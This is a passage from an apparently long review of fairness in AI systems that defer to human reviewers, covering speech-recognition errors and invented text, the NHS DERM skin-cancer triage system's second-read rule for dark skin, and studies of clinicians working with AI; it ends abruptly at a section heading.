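Telling the models which 29 names to expect raised average accuracy only to 76 per cent, so unfamiliar names were not the whole problem. Retraining worked better. The researchers used a voice-cloning program to insert the street names into sentences in 16 other languages, which produced varied pronunciations. They then retrained Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 of these clips, and its accuracy more than doubled for people whose primary language was not English. But when the clips contained different street names from the test, overall accuracy barely changed. A taxi company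 would therefore have to train the model on the streets of each city it serves.

### Invented text

A recogniser can also produce words that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. They ran each recording through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented passages usually changed between runs while the genuine words stayed the same, so the researchers looked for differences and checked them by hand. One speaker said only a few words about bread and peanut butter, and Whisper added recipe instructions that differed each time.

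Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of the others. About 38 per cent of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a medical condition. The true rates are probably higher, since the method compares two runs and misses any invention that is identical in both.

Pauses seem to be part of the cause. On average, recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech for 41 per cent of their length, compared with 15 per cent for other speakers, and inventions were more common in recordings with more silence. OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023. When the researchers repeated the test that December on the 187 recordings that had produced inventions, only 12 still did, 9 of them from people with aphasia. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 recordings through recognisers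 from five other companies.

A later audit by the same five researchers, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap. They confirmed 56 cases in which Whisper invented text, 53 of them in recordings of people with aphasia. This group supplied 70 per cent of the 6,185 recordings, so an even distribution would have given it about 39 cases. The researchers also compared six commercial services and found word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Within this group, the error rate was about 12 per cent for people with the mildest type of aphasia in the sample and 31 per cent for those with the most severe. But the transcripts date from October 2023, before OpenAI's update, so the audit is better evidence about who is at risk than about how often current products fail.

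Whisper's newer versions have not solved the problem for everyone. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words to 511 recordings of people with Indian accents. Its error rate for these speakers was 19 per cent, higher than that of the much smaller Whisper-small. About 43 per cent of the added words came from repetitive loops, which an editor would easily notice, and 9 per cent were invented content that changed the meaning. The five models built on large language models added far fewer words. When the researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate rose more than fourfold for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents.

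Invented text is most dangerous when it sounds like something the person might have said. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that a medical note-taking tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor's visits. A doctor who reads an invented symptom in such a note has no reason to doubt it unless the software flags it.

The studies of invented text did not record confidence scores, so it is unclear whether a confidence threshold would have flagged these passages. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) did record them when it tested a version of Whisper on speech mixed with noise. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 10 to 20 per cent of the words and word fragments in the transcript were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Adjusting the scores reduced the average share of such errors in heavy noise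 from 11.1 to 6.6 per cent. The researchers removed the most obvious inventions before counting and did not compare accents, so their result shows only that Whisper can make many confident errors when it has little usable sound and relies on which words usually follow one another.

### How well confidence scores detect errors

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. They flagged every word below a confidence threshold. Depending on the recogniser, 41 to 55 per cent of the flagged words were errors, and the flags caught 36 to 64 per cent of the errors they could have caught.

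At these averages, a Whisper transcript with 80 wrong words would have about 90 flags. Roughly 43 would mark real errors and 47 would mark correct words, leaving 37 errors unflagged. If each flag led to a request to repeat, the speaker would answer more needless requests than useful ones, and almost half the errors would remain.

Real systems would probably do worse, because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text, which an operator cannot do in advance. They also had to exclude 7,489 words that the recognisers had left out, because a missing word has no confidence score. A threshold may therefore fail to flag places where a recogniser has dropped a speaker's words.

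Flagging doubtful words for a person to check did not help much either. The researchers asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while the recording played, sometimes with doubtful words underlined. The participants removed 47 per cent of the errors with no underlining, 48 per cent with moderate underlining and 45 per cent with more underlining. These differences could be due to chance. But the participants could not replay the recording, so professional editors with more time might make better use of the flags.

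Errors that editors miss can count against the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that mistakes in automatic subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. The study did not establish whether viewers blamed the speaker or the software for the mistakes.

No published study appears to have tested whether confidence scores detect errors equally well for different accents, but there are reasons to expect that they do not. Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence becomes less reliable as transcripts become less accurate, which would affect the groups with the most errors. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) comes closest to a test. It found that a recogniser's confidence varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the sentence, and that recalibrating the scores made them more even across emotions. In the text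 classifiers that Yao and colleagues tested, even correct answers passed the threshold less often outside English, and accented speech could produce the same pattern.

A useful test would report, for each accent, how often the system flags words it transcribed correctly and how often it fails to flag words it got wrong. The first rate would show who has to repeat things unnecessarily, and the second would show whose words the system gets wrong without anyone checking. Word error rates do not account for the system's confidence, so they cannot show how a given confidence threshold would treat each group.

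### Asking only when a repeat would help

Many errors would remain even if the speaker repeated the words. If someone says "their" and the recogniser writes "there", saying the word again more clearly will not help. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, published in October 2026, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi therefore trained a program to predict which errors a clearer repetition would fix.

They used recordings of meetings and dinner parties in which one microphone stood across the room and another was close to each speaker. A recogniser transcribed both versions, and the program learned to identify the places where the distant recording had produced an error that the close one had not. It works while the person is still talking. For each word, or part of a word, it estimates how many errors a repeat would correct:

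*m* = *e* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *l*].

Here *e* is the probability that a repeat would correct an error at that point, *d* is the probability that the error consists of missing words, and *l* is the estimated number of missing words. If *e* is 0.6, *d* is 0.5 and *l* is 3, a repeat should correct 1.2 errors on average. The program groups neighbouring words and asks for a repeat when the expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty for interrupting plus a smaller penalty for each repeated word. It quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks the speaker what came between them. A language model then corrects only that part of the transcript.

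The program was better than earlier methods at finding errors that a repeat could fix. With the threshold set so that 70 per cent of the flagged items were such errors, it found 32 per cent of these errors in one collection of meetings and 39 per cent in another, compared with 25 and 26 per cent for the best earlier method. The program found 49 per cent in one collection of dinner parties but only 10 per cent in the other, which had less than an hour of training data.

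Repeats removed 16 per cent of all word errors in the first collection of meetings when the close microphone supplied the speaker's reply, and 23 per cent when a synthetic voice did. In these tests, the program could interrupt about five times a minute and ask for four words each time. The original transcripts had a word error rate of 30 per cent, so a person speaking 150 words a minute would start with about 45 errors. Five interruptions would remove between 7 and 10 of them. Few people would tolerate so many interruptions in conversation, but they might be worthwhile for a short, important message.

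No real speaker answered any of these requests. Parashar and colleagues point out that people might rephrase or add something new, which would make correction harder. They also warn that speakers whose accents are rare in the training data may be interrupted more often and do more of the correcting. They have not measured this and recommend doing so before anyone deploys such a system.

The method could also interrupt these speakers too rarely, because it learns to ignore errors that the recogniser still makes on a clear recording. If an accent causes errors regardless of sound quality, the program would tend not to ask about them, and the speaker would get fewer interruptions and a worse transcript. But noise can also affect some accents more than others. In the test by Ginjala and colleagues, moderate noise raised the error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent for Indian accents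 and did not raise it for Canadian ones. The program might then interrupt speakers with Indian accents more often, with some benefit to them. Counting interruptions would not be enough to distinguish these cases, so a test would also have to count the remaining errors.

### What speakers report

Diaries can show what it is like to repeat oneself to a machine every day, which tests on recordings cannot. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African American users of speech recognition to keep diaries of their experiences. Errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology was not made for people like them. Participants also changed how they spoke to get better results.

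Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people from a range of cultural backgrounds for *Designing for Harm Reduction*, so their findings do not concern Black users alone. They identified six kinds of harm from poor recognition, beyond inconvenience. They also suggest that a voice assistant should take the blame when it asks someone to try again. This would not reduce the number of repeats, but it might make each one less hurtful.

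These studies reveal burdens that an error rate would miss, but not how common those burdens are. The 30 diaries and 16 interviews are not representative samples, and neither study measured how often a matched group of white or native English speakers had the same experiences. For example, the diaries show that some Black users change their speech, but not what proportion do.

A small survey of people with aphasia also shows that people can be satisfied with speech recognition despite high error rates. Mei and colleagues asked seven people how well it worked for them. Five answered "moderately well", one "very well" and only one "not well at all", although the services made many more errors for people with aphasia. Aphasia often makes typing difficult too, so some people may value an unreliable recogniser because the alternatives are worse. The six who also answered questions about transcripts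 all preferred a version without their false starts and repeated phrases. If a human editor restored every hesitation, the transcript would be more literal but less like what these speakers wanted to say.

The diaries also point to a problem with measuring deferral from a company's records. People who change their accent before speaking to an assistant may be asked to repeat themselves less often, and people who have given up on the assistant are never asked. Both behaviors would make the system's deferral rate for their group look lower.

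## A deployed system: skin cancer triage in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) uses an AI system that can discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer without a dermatologist seeing them. The London company Skin Analytics makes the system, called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). National guidance allows DERM to discharge most patients on its own but calls for a clinician's check if the patient has black or brown skin. Human review of a discharge therefore depends on the patient's skin colour, not on the system's confidence.

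*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, already used DERM. All 18 trusts in the South East of England, which serve 9 million people, began adopting it that autumn. The company says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers.

### From photograph to discharge

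The most detailed account of DERM in use is *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023). Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, followed patients in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022.

A family doctor who suspects skin cancer sends the patient to a photography clinic, where a photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of up to three lesions with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then gives each lesion one of seven labels: three kinds of skin cancer, three less serious conditions that may need treatment or monitoring, and "benign". It chooses the most dangerous diagnosis whose score crosses a threshold, so it labels a growth that is probably harmless as melanoma if the melanoma score is also above the threshold. In the study, the company had set the thresholds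 to catch at least 95 per cent of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90 per cent of basal cell carcinomas.

If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to keep watching them. Discharge is the only decision that DERM can make alone. It defers every other case, with a suggested diagnosis, to a hospital dermatologist, who examines the pictures and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy, other care or nothing further. A confident error is a cancer that DERM labels benign, and an unnecessary deferral is a benign lesion that it labels as something worse.

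The NHS wants automatic discharge because it is short of dermatologists. Doctors made more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24, and 120,000 of these patients waited longer than the standard 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge about 30 per cent of cases.

### The rule for black and brown skin

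In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, approved DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. Under NICE's *Recommendations*, a healthcare professional should review the cases of people with black or brown skin throughout that period. NHS England gives the same advice. It also suggests that a hospital new to DERM consider a second read for everyone at first, then drop it for other patients once staff are confident using the system.

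According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's software can automatically send patients with skin types V and VI to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. The company says this affects 2 to 4 per cent of patients.

This rule defers cases by group membership, which has the same effect as a threshold so high that no lesion on dark skin could pass it. A reviewer who sees every proposed discharge has a chance to catch confident errors, like those that were not deferred in the tests by Koole and colleagues, but also has to read all the easy cases.

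### Reasons for the rule

NICE was willing to let DERM discharge other patients because the evidence suggested it misses about as few cancers as dermatologists do. NICE's *Committee discussion* cites one study in which DERM detected 96 per cent of cancers and dermatologists seeing patients in person detected 94 per cent. In another, DERM detected 94 per cent and dermatologists working from photographs detected 97 per cent. Neither study was designed to prove that the methods are equally good, and the differences could be due to chance.

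None of the patients in the first study and 1 per cent of those in the second had black skin. The committee also noted that skin cancer is harder to detect on black or brown skin, and that later diagnosis has led to worse outcomes. The company's data showed no missed cancers on skin types V and VI, but the committee considered the numbers too small to be sure.

Those numbers appear in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, a record of the comments on its draft guidance. Skin Analytics reported that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on these skin types and caught all 27 melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas and basal cell carcinomas among them. With only 27 cancers, the true detection rate could still be as low as 87 per cent. DERM would have to catch about 72 cancers in a row to rule out a rate below 95 per cent, which would mean assessing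 about 5,300 lesions if cancers remained as rare as in the company's data.

NHS England considers DERM's performance on dark skin similar to its performance overall, but wants the second read because there have been few such cases. Its comments to NICE describe a "dual-pathway" in which DERM assesses the pictures and a dermatologist-led clinic also reviews them. NHS England accepted losing the time savings for a few per cent of patients in return for data on how well DERM works for them. If DERM discharged these patients alone, a missed cancer would usually be found only if the patient came back.

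Skin Analytics calls NICE's position "cautious but understandable" and points out that only 0.5 per cent of British skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. It had objected more strongly to the 2024 draft, which recommended only more research. The company told NICE that keeping people with black or brown skin out of DERM's pathway could worsen existing inequalities, and that collecting statistically convincing data would take much longer than the evidence period allowed. An anonymous commenter proposed using the technology only on skin types for which good evidence already existed. The final rule gives patients with dark skin more access to DERM than that proposal would have, but less than other patients have.

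### Changes in 2026

NICE revised its plans in March 2026 but kept the rule. Its updated *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) still describes the evidence on DERM's accuracy for black or brown skin as limited. NICE no longer considers a direct comparison with dermatologists who work from photographs essential, but its committee cannot recommend DERM for permanent use without data on skin types V and VI.

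Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (May 2026) says that the company has tested DERM mainly on skin types I to IV and advises clinicians to use it "with caution" on other types.

Automatic discharge is spreading. Skin Analytics quotes a government plan to make AI triage standard practice in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, if NICE approves. The South East contract runs for three years, so it will probably still be in force when NICE's evidence period ends in 2028. As more hospitals stop second reads for most of their patients, the difference in treatment will affect more people.

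### Who counts as having black or brown skin

The rule depends on someone recording the patient's skin type correctly. Recording it was optional in the study by Thomas and colleagues, and staff in Birmingham left it out for 63 per cent of the lesions assessed by the first version of DERM and 35 per cent of those assessed by the second. Practice may have improved since, but a blank record could let DERM discharge a patient whom a clinician should have reviewed.

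Type IV skin falls between NICE's categories. The committee described types I to III as white skin and types V and VI as black or brown, and the March 2026 update ties the evidence on black or brown skin to types V and VI. DERM alone can therefore discharge people with type IV skin, although many of them might call their skin brown. The study by Thomas and colleagues included 280 lesions on type IV skin and 94 on types V and VI. Observers often differ by one type, so two photographers could assign the same patient to different pathways.

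While NICE was preparing its guidance, clinical experts advised that studies should measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, a device that records how skin reflects light. NHS England replied that this could identify more accurately who needs the extra check, but that few clinics have the device.

### Benign lesions on dark skin

Even without the rule, DERM may defer patients with dark skin more often. Thomas and colleagues report the share of benign lesions that DERM cleared, or correctly labelled benign. Version A cleared 49 per cent in Birmingham and 41 per cent in West Suffolk. Version B, which replaced it in April 2022, cleared 73 and 70 per cent. On skin types V and VI, the two versions together cleared 39 of 88 benign lesions, or 44 per cent.

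That is close to version A's overall result, but version B assessed about two thirds of the lesions on these skin types (64 of the 94 with a final diagnosis). Thomas and colleagues do not calculate an expected clearance rate for this mix of versions, but their counts allow a rough estimate. If skin type made no difference, DERM should have cleared about 65 per cent of the 88 benign lesions, or 57. It cleared 18 fewer, so it sent 56 per cent of them to a dermatologist instead of the expected 35 per cent or so.

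With only 88 lesions, the true clearance rate could be from about 34 to 55 per cent, still below 65 per cent. The estimate's other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Thomas and colleagues do not break down the 88 lesions by version or hospital. The many lesions with no recorded skin type may differ from the rest, and another 65 lesions on types V and VI had no final diagnosis. Patients with dark skin may also have had different kinds of benign lesion, some of which DERM clears less often on any skin.

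Version B's high clearance rate may not be typical either. The company's economic model for NICE assumed that DERM clears 42 per cent of non-cancer lesions across all patients, based on data from everyday use. The estimate is therefore a reason to publish clearance rates by skin type for the current version, but does not show that a gap still exists.

### What second reads found

During the study by Thomas and colleagues, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge, whatever the patient's skin type. This review took place within 48 hours, and if the dermatologist overturned the discharge, a hospital dermatologist also reviewed the case.

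| | Birmingham, version A | West Suffolk, version A | Birmingham, version B | West Suffolk, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,393 | 168 | 1,486 | 297 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 502 | 81 | 588 | 146 |
| Of these, patients the hospital dermatologist then discharged | 197 | 9 | 232 | 38 |
| Cancers found among the overturned discharges | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

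With version A, second reads led to the discovery of 12 cancers in patients DERM would have discharged, or one for every 130 discharges checked. With version B, the second readers overturned 734 of 1,783 discharges (41 per cent), and nobody found a cancer among them. Hospital dermatologists discharged 270 of the 734 after reviewing them. The other 464 stayed in the hospital system for biopsies, follow-up or other care.

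Some of that care may have been useful. Of the 1,732 lesions that version B labelled benign and that had a final diagnosis, 123 turned out to be precancerous or atypical. It also made sense for the second readers to pass doubtful cases on, because they had less information than the hospital dermatologists, who could sometimes see additional pictures from a better camera.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports ending second reads for low-risk lesions. When they wrote, no patient discharged after an assessment by either version had returned with a cancer in the same lesion, though some had been discharged only about a year earlier. Finding no cancers in 1,783 proposed discharges is also compatible with a true rate of about one in 500. More importantly for the rule, they do not break down the results by skin type. The results are good evidence about version B in a mostly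 white population, but very weak evidence about the patients who still get a second read.

If second readers overturn discharges equally often for dark skin, the rule could add a lot of waiting. At the rates in the study, DERM would send 56 of every 100 benign lesions on skin types V and VI to a hospital dermatologist and clear 44. A second reader would then send on about 18 of the 44, so 74 of the 100 would reach a hospital dermatologist. If DERM could discharge these patients alone and cleared the 65 per cent expected from the mix of versions, 35 would. The calculation treats each lesion as a separate patient, and the small sample makes the result uncertain.

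The rule costs a hospital little. Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by dropping second reads for everyone. If appointments and costs rise in proportion to the number of patients, keeping second reads for 2 to 4 per cent of patients would use 18 to 36 of those appointments and £1,200 to £2,400. The hospital keeps the rest of the savings, while this small group of patients waits longer.

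### Palms, soles and nails

Some lesions go to a dermatologist regardless of the patient's skin type. DERM is not approved for lesions on the palms, the soles, the genitals or mucous membranes, or under the nails. It also cannot assess lesions that are wider than 15 millimetres, ulcerated, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. NICE reports that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible in the company's data from NHS clinics.

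The exclusion of palms, soles and nails affects people with dark skin most because, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, these are the places where they are most likely to develop melanoma. DERM cannot quickly discharge a Black patient with a suspicious mark on the sole of the foot, but it also cannot wrongly clear the mark. Lesions in these places are more likely to be cancerous, so sending them straight to a dermatologist is easier to defend than requiring a second read of every lesion on dark skin.

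The exclusion also limits the data on dark skin. The 27 cancers that DERM caught should not include any on the palms or soles or under the nails, so they provide no evidence of its accuracy there. DERM could meet NICE's evidence requirement for skin types V and VI and still be untested on the melanomas that most often affect these patients.

The safeguard depends on the person taking the photographs recognising which lesions DERM should not assess. Version A labelled two deposits of melanoma beneath the skin as benign, and a panel of dermatologists later judged that neither had been suitable for the service.

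### Protection or a slower service

The rule could protect patients with dark skin who have cancer. Nobody yet has enough data to rule out that DERM misses a larger share of cancers on dark skin. If it does, a second read gives these patients another chance of a timely diagnosis. NICE's external reviewers estimated that if DERM detects 95 per cent of cancers, a professional review could raise the figure to about 98 per cent. The gain on dark skin may be smaller, because the professional may also be less accurate there.

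University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 patients, doctors and members of the public about AI for detecting skin cancer in family doctors' surgeries. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to all three groups, and participants preferred tools that kept a clinician involved over a result from AI alone. By that standard, the patients whom DERM discharges without a clinician, most of whom are white, get the worse service.

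The opposing case is that patients with dark skin wait longer for a review that will rarely help them. The company gave NICE national figures showing that 6.6 per cent of white patients on the urgent pathway turn out to have skin cancer, compared with 0.4 per cent of both Black and Asian patients. If DERM is equally accurate for everyone and review raises detection from 95 to 98 per cent, reviewing all its discharges would catch about 20 more cancers per 10,000 white patients and about one more per 10,000 Black patients. Even if DERM detected only 87 per cent of cancers in Black patients and reviewers caught the same share of its misses, the gain would be about three per 10,000. If the NHS could review only a limited number of cases and its only aim were to find as many cancers as possible, it would review white patients.

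That calculation does not determine whether the rule is justified, because the rule is meant to avoid accepting an unknown risk. NICE has a reasonably good estimate of how often DERM misses cancers in white patients and has accepted that risk, but it has no comparable estimate for patients with dark skin. A cancer that kills one of them is no less serious because such cancers are rare. Their rarity does mean, however, that nearly everyone the rule delays gains nothing medically beyond reassurance and the occasional discovery of a precancerous lesion.

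DERM could also affect patients indirectly, through waiting lists. According to the company's figures, 51 per cent of Black patients with the more dangerous skin cancers are diagnosed outside the urgent pathway, compared with 33 per cent of white patients. Waits outside that pathway can reach 12 months. If DERM frees dermatologists to see those patients sooner, Black patients could gain more from automation than they lose from second reads. NICE's committee was not convinced that DERM would free dermatologists in this way, because some people it discharges from the urgent pathway will need a routine appointment for another skin condition.

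The delay this rule causes depends on who does the review. A company dermatologist who answers within 48 hours adds little time to a pathway with a 28-day standard, unless they make another referral. Waiting in the hospital's own queue could take much longer. A clinician whose trust uses DERM told NICE that sending patients with darker skin for this extra review does not harm their care or experience, but gave no waiting times. NICE has asked the company to record both skin type and the time to diagnosis or discharge, so it should be possible to compare waiting times before the three years are over.

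## Studies of the people who review deferred cases

Whether deferral leads to a better decision depends on the reviewer. Simulations usually assume that reviewers treat a deferred case exactly as they would without the program. Researchers have tested this assumption with clinicians. They have also studied how accurate and even-handed doctors, judges and paid volunteers are when working with or without a program.

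### Clinicians told that the AI defers

For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians in nine American states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each is treated differently, and a patient may have more than one of these causes or none.

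Each clinician read nine cases adapted from real patients' records. The first three came without AI. For the other six, about half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw an AI score for every possible cause. The rest saw some of the scores, and the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score along with a few correct ones. No real system could choose what to defer so well. The results below cover only the diagnoses whose scores the researchers had marked for hiding.

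| | No AI | Score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra unnecessary treatments that the misleading scores had caused, but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians missed 42 per cent of needed treatments when the AI deferred and 31 per cent when there was no AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between the two conditions was not.

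Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that causes whose scores were shown came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may therefore help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians.

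Random assignment makes the comparison between showing and hiding scores fairly strong. The comparison with no AI is weaker because the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The effect may also depend on hiding only part of the AI's output. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, the AI showed either its whole answer or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong answers.

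Jabbour and colleagues do not break down their results by patients' race or sex. If the effect is the same for everyone, a group that the system defers more often will suffer more from it. With deferral rates of 10 and 25 per cent, an 11-point rise in missed treatments among deferred cases would mean about 1.1 and 2.8 extra missed treatments for every 100 patients who need one. Any fairness criterion that includes human error would have to use the error rate of reviewers who know the system has deferred.

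### Doctors' accuracy on light and dark skin

Reviewers may also be less accurate for some patients than for others. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, ran an online experiment whose participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The 364 photographs in the experiment showed 46 skin diseases and were spread almost evenly across skin types. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses. An AI system then suggested one, which the doctor could put first, add to the list or ignore.

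Before seeing the suggestion, dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38 per cent of the time and generalists 19 per cent. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on skin types V and VI than on types I to IV. The dermatologists' difference could be due to chance, but their first choice was right five points less often on dark skin, which is a clearer result. Generalists who saw mostly or only white patients did seven points worse on dark skin.

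The doctor's training affected diagnostic accuracy much more than the patient's skin tone did. If a service sends patients with dark skin to a dermatologist and leaves everyone else with a generalist, the patients with dark skin may wait longer but are likely to get more accurate diagnoses.

The standard version of the AI was right 47 per cent of the time. On the eight main diseases in the experiment, its suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27 to 36 per cent among dermatologists and from 13 to 22 per cent among generalists. Although the AI was about equally accurate on all skin types, its suggestions widened the generalists' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points. These figures imply that generalists improved on both, but less on dark skin. The dermatologists' gap did not clearly change. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about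 which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, which would make it harder to judge a suggestion.

Screen design also had a large effect. When the button for ranking the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom of the list instead of the top, the share of correct first diagnoses was 12 percentage points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among generalists.

The experiment is a good measure of how doctors perform with a single photograph and no chance to question or examine the patient. It does not test deferral, because the AI made a suggestion for every photograph. Doctors would probably do worse on a queue of only the photographs that were difficult for the AI.

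### Referrals by doctors

Doctors also pass cases on when they are unsure. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, generalists wanted a dermatologist's opinion in 28 per cent of cases, and were 4.4 percentage points more likely to want one when the patient had dark skin. For patients with dark skin, dermatologists were more likely to order a biopsy for two common conditions that are not life-threatening, but less likely to order one for a potentially fatal lymphoma. These patients would therefore have had more unnecessary biopsies and fewer necessary ones.

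*Patient-specific and provider-specific predictors of urgent care referral to dermatology* (Rodriguez Orengo, Moynihan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in real referrals. It examined 6,988 visits for skin problems to eight urgent-care centres affiliated with the University of Rochester in New York. By its counts, staff referred 9.3 per cent of White patients and 19.8 per cent of non-White patients to dermatology.

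Much of this difference reflects where patients went and which conditions they had. For example, centres closer to the dermatology clinic referred more people. After adjustment for location, diagnosis, insurance and other factors, the odds of referral were still 1.43 times as high for non-White patients as for White patients. Applied to the White patients' referral rate of 9.3 per cent, that would give a rate of about 13 per cent.

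The records did not show how severe each condition was, so the extra referrals may have been justified. Staff may also have been less sure about disease on darker skin. Of the 31 staff who answered a survey, 18 named uncertainty about the diagnosis as one of their three main reasons for referring patients. The survey had no question about skin colour.

Only 47.9 per cent of referred patients saw a dermatologist, and the average wait was 39 days. Of the 186 referred patients who received no treatment at the first visit, 85 never saw a dermatologist. The odds of referral were almost five times as high for uninsured patients as for privately insured ones, but only 21.7 per cent of the uninsured patients attended, compared with 48.7 per cent of insured ones. Rodriguez Orengo and colleagues do not report attendance or waiting times by race, so it is unclear whether the extra referrals of non-White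 patients led to more specialist visits or just more missed appointments.

In the laboratory experiments, participants answer immediately, and nobody has to wait 39 days, take time off work or pay a bill. A correct answer therefore counts as a success even if a real patient would never have reached the doctor who gave it.

### Lists of possible answers

A reviewer may receive a prediction set, or list of possible answers. Researchers have often treated such lists as fair if they have "equalized coverage", meaning that the list contains the right answer equally often for every group. If *C*(*X*) is the list for case *X* and *Y* is the right answer, then

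P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*) | group *a*) is the same for every group *a*.

Cresswell and colleagues propose "equalized set size" instead, which means that the average length of the list is the same:

E(length of *C*(*X*) | group *a*) is the same for every group *a*.

A list of two possible answers narrows the choice much more than a list of ten, which may hardly help. If a model is less accurate for one group, the operator can raise that group's coverage (how often the list includes the correct answer) only by making its lists longer. Giving every group equal coverage therefore usually conflicts with giving every group equally short lists.

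To find out which one matters more to the people who use the lists, Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 online participants, 200 for each of three tasks. In the first, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose that person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a short biography and chose from 10 occupations. In the third, they listened to an actor and chose from eight emotions. The researchers grouped the people in the photographs by age and the people in the biographies and recordings by gender.

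A quarter of the participants in each task had no help. The others saw lists of possible answers built by one of three methods, each meant to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. One method used the same cut-off for every group, and another used a separate cut-off for each group so that the lists would include the right answer equally often for all groups.

For each group, the researchers compared the odds of a correct answer with and without the lists. With separate cut-offs, the lists multiplied the odds by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people. If participants got 60 per cent right for both groups without the lists, they would get about 67 per cent right for younger people and 58 per cent for older people with them. Dividing the larger multiplier by the smaller gives a measure of unequal benefit, here 1.51. A value of 1 would mean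 that the lists helped every group equally.

| Task and method | Largest gap in set coverage (points) | Largest gap in average list length | Unequal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, same cut-off | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, separate cut-offs | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, same cut-off | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, separate cut-offs | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings, same cut-off | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
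| Recordings, separate cut-offs | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalizing coverage made the benefit less equal. The individual figures are uncertain, and the apparent harm to older people could be due to chance. The measure also cannot fall below 1, so random variation tends to push it up. Still, finding the same result in three different tasks is reasonable evidence that equal coverage does not ensure equal benefit.

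The case for equal list length is weaker. The third method, which aimed for a fixed average length across all cases, produced list lengths that differed by only 0.01 between men's and women's biographies. But its unequal benefit was 1.34, about the same as with equalized coverage. Cresswell and colleagues base their recommendation on a correlation across tasks and methods, and did not test a method designed to equalize length between groups.

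They also suggest equalizing how often a list contains just one answer. If a system defers whenever a list has more than one answer, this equalizes deferral rates. But participants in the experiment decided every case, whereas a deferring system would decide the one-answer cases itself. The experiment therefore does not contradict the finding by Jones and colleagues that equal deferral rates can leave a badly served group further behind.

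### A follow-up with language models

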